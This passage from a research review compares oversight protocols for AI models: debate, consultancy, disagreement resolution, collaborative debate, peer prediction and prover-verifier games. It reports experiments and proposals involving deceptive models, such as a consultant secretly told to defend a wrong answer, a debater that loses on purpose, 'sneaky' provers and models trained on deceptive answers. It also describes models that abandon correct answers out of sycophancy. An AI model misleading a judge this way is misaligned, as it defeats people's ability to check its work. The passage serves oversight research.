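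For GPT-4o and Claude, double consultancy beat disagreement resolution on average, by 59.3% to 56.5%. That advantage comes entirely from Humanity's Last Exam. On GPQA and SuperGPQA, disagreement resolution led by about 65.7% to 60.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude began with the right answer to 56 of the 88 questions and GPT-4o to the other 32. After their discussions, GPT-4o-mini answered only 34 correctly.

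Jiang and colleagues suggest that on very complex tasks, the effort of following a long exchange may outweigh the benefits of resolving the disagreement. But the published judge prompt leaves out the earlier turns, and the judge nearly always accepted what the consultants had agreed on. The consultants abandoned the right answers during their discussion, before the judge was involved.

There are no double consultancy results for the balanced questions. Getting them would take few resources and would show whether the discussion still helps when neither consultant is usually right.

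### How much did the judge check?

GPT-4o-mini accepted 363 of the 365 answers on which GPT-4o and Claude agreed, and all 242 on which GLM and Kimi agreed. The accuracies imply that more than 200 of the 605 accepted answers were wrong.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, could reject an agreed answer, but the prompt asked it to confirm that the consultants' shared logic was sound. It had good reason to accept agreed answers, since about three in five were right and it could answer only about one question in five correctly by itself. But a short program that copied the agreed answer, and picked between the consultants' answers at random when they still disagreed, would have scored about the same. The 62.1% is best read as the accuracy of two capable models after a discussion, with a weak model passing on the result.

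To test whether a judge can act as a check, an experimenter could mix agreements known to be wrong with agreements known to be right and compare how often the judge accepts each kind. To measure how much the judge relies on agreement itself, the experimenter could hide that the consultants agree and show only one chain of reasoning.

According to Jiang and colleagues' lay summary, the protocol also helps when the consultants cannot agree, because they make the remaining disagreement clearer and easier for the judge to check. Only 12 of the exchanges judged by GPT-4o-mini ended in disagreement, far too few to test this claim. Researchers could test it by stopping the discussion after one turn, which would leave more disputes open, and then comparing judges who see the consultants' lists of conflicts with judges who see their original arguments.

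### Stronger judges

Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge for the GPT-4o and Claude exchanges and ranked the three judges within each benchmark by their unaided accuracy. Disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judge, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the other two ranks. This fits their theory that a better judge gets more out of a debate but has little influence on answers the consultants have already settled.

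The ranking of judges is fragile because the weakest judge varies by benchmark. GPT-4o-mini scored lower than Gemma on GPQA (24.6% against 26.2%) and on Humanity's Last Exam, but higher on SuperGPQA. The difference on GPQA is two questions. The researchers left GLM and Kimi out of this comparison because the judges used with that pair were too similar in ability.

We therefore don't know whether the 21-point gain with GLM and Kimi would hold with a better judge. If their discussions went the same way, debate would catch up only if the judge picked the right side in more than about 68% of debates. Repeating the GLM and Kimi debates with several judges of clearly different ability would show where the advantage reverses.

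### Why one pair did so much better

Jiang and colleagues attribute this result to the consultants' calibration. They calculated a Brier score from each consultant's stated confidence, counting low, medium and high as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They also counted how often each consultant kept or changed its answer in a turn. The first two columns below come from those counts.

| Consultant | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Calibration score when right | Calibration score when wrong |
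|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% | 0.125–0.135 | 0.450–0.471 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% | 0.106–0.128 | 0.411–0.425 |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% | 0.068–0.075 | 0.536–0.549 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% | 0.075–0.090 | 0.504–0.528 |

Lower scores are better. Jiang and colleagues conclude that consultants were well calibrated when they moved towards the truth or stayed with it, and badly calibrated otherwise. But a consultant that always reported high confidence would produce the same pattern, scoring 0.0625 when it was right and 0.5625 when it was wrong. GLM's scores are very close to those numbers, so it must have reported high confidence almost every time.

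The consultants' overall average scores ranged from 0.24 for Kimi to 0.27 for GPT-4o. A consultant that always said "medium" would score 0.25. Stated confidence therefore contained very little information about who was right, and it can't explain why GLM and Kimi did better.

The rates at which consultants changed their answers explain more. Discussion can lead to the truth only if consultants are more likely to switch when they are wrong. Of the four models in this experiment, only Kimi clearly met this condition, giving up wrong answers nearly twice as often as right ones. GLM leaned the same way, and Claude was only slightly more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4o switched about 86% of the time whether it was right or wrong, so the judge could not infer from a switch which answer was correct.

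A developer could measure these rates on questions with known answers before relying on a pair. More pairs need to be tested to show whether the rates predict success, because with only two, almost any difference between the pairs would appear to predict it.

### What produced the changes of mind?

In disagreement resolution, unlike in debate, the consultants could change their answers and had to list their conflicts, and the judge knew whether they agreed. The experiment did not test the discussion without the list of conflicts, so it cannot show that looking for a crux helps. GLM and Kimi often agreed after a single turn, which left little room to narrow a dispute gradually.

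Removing one feature at a time would separate these effects. For instance, debaters could be free to concede, or consultants could exchange reasoning without listing conflicts. A third version would ask each consultant to reconsider its answer without seeing the other's. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, ran this kind of control with seven models checking computer code. When the models reconsidered without seeing each other's opinions, unanimity rose by 79.6% as much as it did after a round of discussion. Some of the agreement between GPT-4o and Claude, or GLM and Kimi, might also have come from reconsideration alone.

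### What the experiment left out

The filter on questions removed every case where both consultants were wrong, which a supervisor cannot do without knowing the answers. Suppose neither model is right in 30 out of 100 disagreements. If the protocol scores 62.1% on the 70 where one model is right and rarely produces a right answer on the other 30, the supervisor ends up with about 43 right answers. Debate's accuracy would fall by the same proportion, so the ranking might hold, but running both protocols on every disagreement would give a realistic error rate.

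No people served as judges. A person might read the agreed reasoning more critically than GPT-4o-mini did, or might trust two agreeing experts just as much. GPQA would suit a study with human judges, since skilled non-experts score only 34% on its hardest questions even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis. Researchers could randomly assign people to debate, double consultancy, disagreement resolution, or only the agreed answer. If people given only the answer did as well as those given the reasoning, the reasoning would not be helping them check the answer.

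None of the models was trained under either protocol, and Kenton and colleagues point out that the theory of debate guarantees accurate supervision only once training against the judge has converged. Debate's 49.2% may therefore understate what trained debaters could achieve. A proper comparison would train copies of the same model under each protocol, with the same judge, and track accuracy on questions whose answers are not used in the reward. An early lead for disagreement resolution could shrink or reverse as the consultants learned what the judge accepts.

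The judge stayed silent until the end. An active judge could ask why a consultant had changed its position. To test whether such questions help, researchers could compare a judge who asks one question per turn with a control that replaces the judge's questions with a stock question that ignores what the consultants have said. If both worked equally well, any benefit would come from the extra prompt to think rather than from the judge's mediation.

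The most serious omission is that Jiang and colleagues did not test dishonest consultants. In their closest test, on 126 GPQA questions, they made either GPT-4o or Claude more persuasive, or told it to flatter the other into agreeing. They increased persuasiveness by having the other consultant pick the most convincing of two or four drafts. The judge answered 84 to 90 questions correctly in every version, compared with 85 without these changes. That is mildly reassuring, but both consultants were still defending answers they had reached honestly. GPT-4o also changed its mind so readily that extra persuasion could make little difference.

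To test this directly, researchers could secretly instruct one consultant to argue for a wrong answer and never give it up, then run the same questions as debates. The rates in the table suggest that if Kimi and Claude resisted a liar only as well as they resisted an honest mistake, Kimi would still be defending the right answer after five turns in about 21% of exchanges, and Claude in about 5%. In nearly all the other exchanges, the judge would see both consultants support a wrong answer.

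## Is agreement between AI models a sign that they are right?

In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the judges accepted nearly every answer that the consultants agreed on, but only about three in five of those answers were right. Trusting agreement is reasonable only if each model chooses the right answer more often than any particular wrong one and the models' mistakes are at least partly independent. Discussion makes their mistakes less independent, because each model's answer then depends on what the other has written.

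### What agreement is worth

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 49% of the questions and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58% of the questions and are right on 84% of those. If each were right only 40% of the time, their agreed answers would be right 31% of the time, and a supervisor would do better to reject them.

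Agreement is stronger evidence of correctness when a question has more answer options, because models that err independently are less likely to choose the same wrong answer. If two such models are each 70% accurate and three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, both models pick the same wrong option on only 3% of questions, and 94% of the answers they agree on are right.

Shared errors can completely remove the benefit of checking whether two models agree. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an experiment in which two AI agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. If the missions had been yes-or-no questions, the agents' agreed answers would have been right 72% of the time with independent errors. With the measured overlap,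 they would have been right 62% of the time, no better than the second agent alone.

For two models with the same accuracy a, whose errors have correlation ρ, the probabilities are

P(both right) = a² + ρa(1 − a)

P(both wrong) = (1 − a)² + ρa(1 − a)

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports an average ρ of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and 0.47 between models from different families. The table shows how often agreed answers would be right if each model were 70% accurate.

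| Correlation between errors | When both are wrong, they always give the same answer | When both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 84% | 90% |
| 0.47 (different families) | 76% | 84% |
| 0.68 (one model asked twice) | 73% | 82% |

Agreement can be excellent evidence when models rarely give the same wrong answer. Liu had four models from different developers solve each problem separately. On 500 mathematics problems, they were unanimous 85% of the time, and 99.5% of their unanimous answers were right. On GPQA's science questions, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time. The models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer because they all followed the same convention, such as giving heat in the textbook's usual unit when the question required another. The majority answer was right on only 36.9% of the GPQA questions, which is oddly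 low for these models, so the exact percentages may not hold in a different setup.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

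Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They found that model judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A judge that shares the consultants' mistake is likely to find their reasoning sound, so its approval adds little evidence that they are right.

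Some wrong options would tempt almost anyone, which inflates these match rates. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and estimated how often each pair should give the same wrong answer by looking at how the other 36 models went wrong on the same questions. They then calculated

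κ = (observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches)

A κ of zero means two models share no more errors than expected. The average κ was about 0.14, so tempting wrong answers do not explain all the shared errors.

Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to find pairs of models whose errors were more independent. They compressed the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts, such as requests for a pun about peanuts, and measured how much two models' texts had in common after allowing for which characters each used. Pairs with the least in common had a κ of 0.086, against 0.167 for pairs with the most. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made no difference. A supervisor could use the compression test to choose consultants, though Tieman and Markou have not shown that this makes the combined answers more accurate.

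Models' errors can overlap much more in specialised subjects. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it. *ClinEdge* (2026) reports that on 9 of 11 multiple-choice medical cases, most of the seven AI systems tested picked the same wrong option. That benchmark collects unusual cases on which leading models fail, so it overstates how often this would happen in ordinary practice.

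Nobody can check a forecast in advance either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between people. This comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research. Some of the correlation is also unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

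Asking more models does not reliably solve the problem. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) polled models on five benchmarks where answers are hard to check. Polling did not consistently improve accuracy, even with 25 times the compute used for a single answer.

### What discussion does to independence

The models in these measurements answered separately. Disagreement resolution starts only when models' separate answers differ, so any agreement it reaches requires at least one model to change its answer. If one model adopted the other's answer every time, they would always agree, but their answers would be exactly as accurate as the copied model's.

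*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses discussion between copies of one model by treating each copy as keeping a tally of support for every answer. In each round, a copy adds to its tally the answers it has read and the result of its own critique of the reasoning. Suppose a copy's tally is 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It reads two answers from peers that are also right 60% of the time. On average, these add 1.2 to the right side and 0.8 to the wrong side. The tally becomes 7.2 to 4.8, which is still 60%, so reading the peers' answers has not moved the copy towards the right answer.

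Now suppose that the model's critique adds one more unit of support, of which 0.8 goes to the right answer. The belief rises to 8/13, or 61.5%. In general,

expected change in belief = δ / (S + C)

S is the old total of the tally (10) and C is the amount added in the round (3). δ is the critique's advantage, which is the support it gives the right answer (0.8) minus the support the existing belief would have given (0.6). If the critique is no better than the existing belief, δ is zero and discussion does not help on average, and if it is worse, discussion does harm. Even a good critique helps less each round, because the total keeps growing.

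Meanwhile, the models read increasingly similar text, which should make their answers more alike. The analysis gives the effective number of voters among N models as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their answers. Five models with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.3 independent voters. If discussion raises the correlation to 0.7, they count as only 1.3. This would explain why accuracy often peaks after a round or two and then declines, but the rise in correlation is an argument here and not a measurement. The analysis also assumes that a model's peers hold the same average belief as the model itself, which is less plausible for two different consultants.

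Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) observed the decline in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. They formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group exchanged answers and reasoning for two rounds, and the researchers compared majority votes before and after. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten groups, though often by only a point or two. On general-knowledge questions, it fell in seven groups, including a drop from 40% to 28% in the group of one Llama and two Mistrals. On school mathematics, it rose in six. Discussion may have done the least harm in mathematics because a step in a calculation is easier to check than a claim about common sense.

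Models that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group shared it. Wynn and colleagues then told the models that they would earn a point for every correct answer and should maximise their total. This did not reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases it increased them. These are small, old models, so current ones may resist conformity better, but the result is a reason not to rely on a prompt to prevent it.

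### Models that are too agreeable

Language models tend to agree too readily with the people they talk to, a habit called sycophancy. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied the same habit between models by having pairs drawn from Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B discuss questions for five rounds. When the two began with different answers and one was right, both ended up accepting the right answer in only 14% to 20% of cases on common-sense questions and 37% to 45% on harder academic ones. In the remaining cases, they either never settled the dispute or agreed on a wrong answer. When a judge chose between the models' answers instead, it did not do much better than a coin toss, picking the right one in 54% to 64% of such disputes.

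Yao and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to score each model's sycophancy, meaning how far it echoed others without reasoning independently. The scores correlated strongly (0.90) with how often a model abandoned a right answer. Part of that correlation comes from the scoring method, because they had instructed GPT-5-mini to count changing an answer to match others as a sign of sycophancy.

In their more direct test, they prompted each model to be anything from a "troublemaker", which readily disagrees, to a "peacemaker", which values harmony even at the expense of accuracy. The worst pairs usually contained two peacemakers. The best often combined different temperaments, although on common-sense questions the pair of Qwen and Llama did best as two troublemakers. The best and worst settings differed only modestly, by at most 5.9 percentage points. In disagreement resolution, both consultants are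 told to take the other's argument seriously, and these results suggest trying it with one consultant that is harder to persuade.

### Judges who have to reach a verdict together

Carro and colleagues tested conformity in panels of judges who had all read the same debate. The experiment shows what happens when a protocol pushes models towards a shared answer. It is indirect evidence about consultants in disagreement resolution, because they are trying to settle their own dispute, whereas the judges were deliberating about someone else's arguments.

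Every judge in the uniform panels was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave each judge either a correct or a mistaken general belief about the topic, so that the correct side had a majority of one in half the panels and the mistaken side in the other half. After reading the debate, the judges discussed it for three rounds.

When three judges had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels where most judges held the correct belief, in which accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. When judges discussed the question without having to agree, accuracy hardly changed (51.1% before the debate and 50.0% after the discussion). Voting without any discussion gave 53.8% accuracy, or 55.3% when the votes were weighted by confidence. Both voting methods were significantly more accurate than forced consensus, but neither was significantly more accurate than the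 same judges before the debate.

In the three-judge panels that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges changed their answers. Discussion raised the accuracy of judges with the mistaken belief from 3.9% to 15.3% and lowered the accuracy of those with the correct belief from 97.1% to 84.7%. Both groups moved towards their panel's majority view, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

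Correct minorities also gave way more often than mistaken ones.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who switched | Mistaken minority judges who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, all copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, all copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones, even though they had reported higher confidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may have been more persuasive, or that judges given a mistaken belief held to it more firmly. If the second explanation is right, the result is partly a product of the prompts.

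Mixed panels reversed the pattern. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform ones fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The reversal is statistically significant for seven judges (p < 0.001) but could easily be chance for three (p = 0.21). Two consultants from different developers are more like a mixed panel than a uniform one, which is somewhat reassuring for disagreement resolution. But two consultants who disagree have no majority, so the experiment cannot show which one would give way.

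People did best when they judged independently and the researchers combined their votes. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it with simple voting, and from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Other people also discussed the debate in small groups for up to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The final scores are close, so voting's larger gain is due in large part to its lower starting point.

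### When one model is trying to deceive

Models can agree on a wrong answer because they happen to make the same mistake or because one deliberately misleads the other. Disagreement resolution assumes that models cooperate, while Irving and colleagues designed debate for models that may deceive. Jiang and colleagues point out that a dishonest model would threaten debate too, but the two protocols give a model very different reasons to object to a lie it has noticed.

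Suppose Alice gives a false answer, Bob knows it is false, and the judge in a debate would side with Bob 60% of the time if he objected. If the debate gives one point for winning, Bob would average 0.6 points for objecting and get nothing for letting the false answer pass. In disagreement resolution, he gets nothing either way. If a developer gave both consultants one point for agreeing, and an objection cut the chance of agreement from 100% to 70%, Bob would average 0.7 points for objecting and get one point for staying quiet.

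Debate also rewards objections to true answers. If Alice is right and Bob attacks her anyway, he still wins 40% of the time. The mere fact that a debater objects is therefore no evidence of an error, and the judge has to assess the objection itself. An objection from an honest consultant is more informative because the consultant could have agreed. This is no longer true if the consultant is dishonest or has learned in training that agreeing is rewarded.

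The calculation for debate also assumes that Bob has been trained to win. In the experiment that compared the two protocols, both the debaters and the consultants were only following prompts. A dishonest model could lose such a debate on purpose without penalty. Training would protect against this because a debater that let lies pass would repeatedly lose reward. But training that rewarded something other than cooperation would probably override an instruction to cooperate, since Brown-Cohen and Kenton's critic largely stopped conceding even when told to put the truth first.

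Correlation between the models makes honest mistakes harder to catch, but it makes deliberate lies easier to catch if the other model has a reason to speak up. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, Bob probably shares many of Alice's mistaken beliefs and will not challenge them under either protocol. But when Alice knowingly says something false, Bob probably knows it is false too.

### What a reward for agreement would teach

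Two models trained to agree could learn to do so without considering the question. The pair in the first example, each right 70% of the time with independent errors, agree on 58% of yes-or-no questions. If both learned to answer "yes" to everything, they would agree on all of them, and their agreement would carry no information. Training would also reward less obvious habits, such as always deferring to the longer argument or to the model that sounded more confident.

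Rewarding agreement can work when the model has no influence over its peers. Liu trained small models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) on their own answers that matched the consensus of other models. This produced most of the improvement that training on the true answers would have given. The other models answered separately, so the model in training could neither persuade them nor develop shared habits with them, though it could still learn any mistakes they had in common. Two consultants in a discussion, however, can influence each other at every turn, and training would change both.

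*Learning from Self-Debate* rewards correctness instead. During training, a model reads two of its own earlier solutions, which usually conflict, and writes a new answer. It gains a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong, whether or not it agrees with either solution. The researchers report that models trained this way benefited more from later discussion and got better at solving problems alone. But the method needs questions with known answers, and the researchers trained and tested it on mathematics. A developer who used it to train consultants for questions that nobody can check would have to hope that the habit of judging arguments on their merits carried over from mathematics, including to arguments from a model trying to mislead.

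## Can models criticise each other without competing to win?

Debate rewards a model for successfully attacking a true answer, while rewarding agreement gives it a reason to leave a false answer unchallenged. Some designs try to keep the criticism without rewarding either victory or agreement. A long debate may not be needed, since Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gives most of debate's benefit.

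The instructions in debate experiments often rule out cooperation. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that "winning the game is the primary objective" and forbade them to concede. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) instead ask debaters to help the judge, a method they call Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate (ColMAD).

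### What victory and agreement leave out

Chen, Niu and colleagues argue that competitive and consensus-seeking discussions both lead to "debate hacking", in which models put their assigned goal ahead of the truth. When models compete over whether an AI-written maths problem meets its requirements, they misread the requirements and call the problem "fundamentally flawed" to sway the judge. When they seek consensus, they repeat each other's points almost word for word, and a strong model often abandons a correct judgement to agree with a weaker partner.

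The paper models competitive debate as cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. If both debaters say whatever suits their side, a sensible judge ignores them, and then neither debater can gain by saying something else. This is a Nash equilibrium, so competition doesn't guarantee that the judge learns anything. Consensus loses information in another way, because the models may drop the disagreements that would have changed the verdict.

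From this, Chen, Niu and colleagues derive a ranking in which collaboration is at least as good as consensus, and consensus is at least as good as competition. The ranking depends largely on their definitions. They assess competitive debate at its worst equilibrium and the other two at their best, and they define collaborative models as ones that already aim to inform the judge. The ranking therefore describes what such models could achieve, not whether a prompt can produce them. They accept that competitive debate can also be informative, as it was for Khan and colleagues.

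### How ColMAD works

1. Two models separately decide whether a response contains an error. If they agree, ColMAD accepts their answer.
2. If they disagree, each defends its own answer, but its instructions are to seek the truth together, supply what the other missed and adopt the other's valid points.
3. Each names two to four tests that could settle the matter, such as whether the response breaks a particular requirement, and applies them to both sides.
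4. Each quotes the relevant requirements, states the other's strongest correct point, names one way its own argument could fail, and gives its confidence. Software marks the quotations that match the text exactly.
5. A judge reads the whole transcript and decides.

In ColMAD, each model starts with a side but may end its turn by endorsing the other answer. Unlike disagreement resolution, ColMAD doesn't stop when the models agree, and the judge sees the objections raised along the way. It can't catch an error that both models miss at the start, because they never discuss it.

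### Did it find more errors?

The main test used RealMistake, a collection of AI responses that people have checked for errors. GPT-4 wrote 140 responses for each of three tasks: composing maths problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question can be answered. About 62% of the responses contained an error. The models reviewing them tended to miss different errors. A judge who sided with the right model whenever either was right would have made 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than the better model alone.

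Chen, Niu and colleagues focus on the F2 score, which penalises a missed error four times as heavily as a false alarm:

F2 = 5 × TP / (5 × TP + 4 × FN + FP)

TP is the number of faulty responses that the judge flags, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of sound responses it flags. The table gives average F2 over ten runs, as a percentage. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

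| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

ColMAD beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points and consensus-seeking by 0.6 to 2.6. Part of the gap with competitive debate arose because the competitive debaters argued even about responses they had already agreed on. Competitive debate improved when the researchers limited it to disagreements, but it still scored lower than ColMAD for every pair of models.

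These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that flagged every response as faulty would have an average F2 of about 89, higher than any model or protocol in the experiment. ColMAD came close to doing that on the maths problems. Its published scores for a single run with GPT-4o mini and Llama imply that it flagged all 87 faulty responses and 48 of the 53 sound ones. Its accuracy was therefore 66%, compared with 58% for competitive debate and 62% for flagging everything. When GPT-4o mini worked with the stronger DeepSeek-R1, ColMAD's accuracy on the same task was 75%, but DeepSeek-R1 alone reached 80%.

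ColMAD avoided the damage that competition caused, which was mostly that judges failed to catch errors. But the evidence that it improves on a good single model is weak.

The main experiments didn't test weak supervision either, because the judge was as capable as one of the debaters. In a smaller test, two copies of GPT-4o mini argued with the weaker Mistral 7B as judge. ColMAD scored 74.4 and competitive debate 53.2, while GPT-4o mini scored 82.2 on its own. None of the experiments used human judges.

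Chen, Niu and colleagues also counted faults in the transcripts and found that ColMAD reduced invented evidence, overconfidence and repetition, but some overconfident claims remained. The researchers attribute these to language models' general tendency to express high confidence in claims they cannot verify. Asking models for confidence estimates and self-criticism may do little to reduce this overconfidence, since removing those two instructions and the quotation system together lowered average F2 by less than one point.

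### Paying for information instead of persuasion

ColMAD's models had no stake in the outcome, so Chen, Niu and colleagues suggest training models with a reward for the information that each message adds about the truth:

I(Y; m | X₀, M)

Here Y is the true answer, m is the new message, X₀ is the models' initial reasoning, and M is the discussion so far. The quantity measures how much m reduces uncertainty about Y for an ideal reader who has already read X₀ and M, so a message that only repeats an earlier point scores zero, however well it is worded.

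Information in this sense does not require honesty. A model that always argued for the wrong answer would be perfectly informative to a reader who knew its habit, and would mislead everyone else. A safer reward would depend on what happens to the actual judge:

reward = log₂(judge's probability for the true answer after the message ÷ probability before it)

Suppose the judge starts at 50%. A message that raises the judge's confidence in the true answer to 95% earns 0.93, while one that does the same for the false answer loses 3.32. A model that moves the judge to 95% therefore loses reward on average unless it is right more than 78% of the time. Moving the judge only to 70% lowers that threshold to about 60%. The reward thus discourages overconfidence, which ColMAD's prompts did not eliminate.

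### Measuring information without the answer

This formula requires the true answer, and using the judge's final verdict in its place would bring back the reward for persuasion.

Market making, which Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, comes close to letting models criticise each other without competing to win. As *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes it, one model predicts the answer a person will give at the end of the procedure, and a second model earns reward for arguments that change the prediction. After a fixed number of arguments, the person reads them all and answers, and the first model is trained on that answer. A misleading argument is risky for the second model only if a later argument can undo its effect. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) reports an implementation between language models and lists designing rewards that models cannot game among the remaining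 difficulties.

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps someone predict what others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a weak model, which they call the expert, to make the predictions:

score = log P(another model's answer, given this one) − log P(another model's answer)

An answer gets a positive score if reading it raises the probability that the expert gives to a second model's answer, for example from 20% to 50%. Someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a well-informed answer should help the expert predict the second model's answer more than an evasive one would. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when all the models share prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives them a higher score.

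They also tested the score in training. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it to prefer high-scoring answers then recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. The method seems to need a weak expert, because a stronger one can work out the answer itself and learns little from what it reads. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, scores for individual answers were slightly negatively correlated with correctness.

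Peer prediction can reward mistakes that models share, because those mistakes also help to predict the models' answers. Peer prediction scores tracked accuracy fairly well across science and mathematics subjects (a correlation of 0.66) and less well elsewhere (0.33), with almost no relationship in the humanities. In one test with four models, deceptive answers outscored honest ones when at least two of the models were deceptive.

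*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tries another score of this kind, the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If 40% of responses say "yes" when the typical prediction was 25%, "yes" earns a bonus. The paper's respondents are repeated samples from one model, so a misconception that is more common than the model expects would also earn the bonus.

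Occasional checks on the truth may be more dependable. A developer could have experts settle a random sample of questions and apply the first formula to those, without telling the models which ones. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies a related problem, in which models claim a limited number of places by reporting how relevant something is, and a supervisor can check only a few reports. Random checks work even when questions are expensive to settle, as long as experts can settle them.

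### Training a model to be easy to check

Another approach dispenses with discussion and makes a single model's work easier to follow. In OpenAI's experiment with prover-verifier games, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used school mathematics problems with known answers. Each round had two stages:

1. The researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
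2. They trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In its "helpful" role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong ones that did.

The sneaky solutions gave the next verifier harder examples to learn from. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution.

The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to check each solution. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge as the rounds went on. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as the untrained model's solutions, although the prover solved many more problems. It is encouraging that a small model could stand in for a hurried person, though the checkers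 understood the subject, school mathematics.

The helpful prover's solutions were clearer, but it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. This gap is known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid it by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution, keeping the same answer, so that a verifier can check it. The translator's versions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's and 22.3% for an ordinary prover-verifier game. Kim and Lee did not have people check the rewritten solutions. They also suggest that the ordinary game may have done badly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing.

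No other model argues against a solution when the verifier reads it. The verifier has to recognise a deceptive solution from its training, so its size matters. Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training was unstable with a much smaller verifier, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. Unlike peer prediction, the method also needs known answers at both stages.

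### Proving a result without an opponent

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts such training with "self-proving" models, which must convince a fixed checking program every time they answer. The program is secure against any model, however deceptive, but the method only works if someone can write the program. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends this kind of proof to tasks that depend on human judgement, which nobody can write as a program.

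Suppose a model claims that a lawyer would accept at least 90% of 10,000 contract clauses. Suppose also that the true share is never within one percentage point of 90%, so changing 1% of the lawyer's answers could not reverse the result. One of their protocols would then work roughly as follows:

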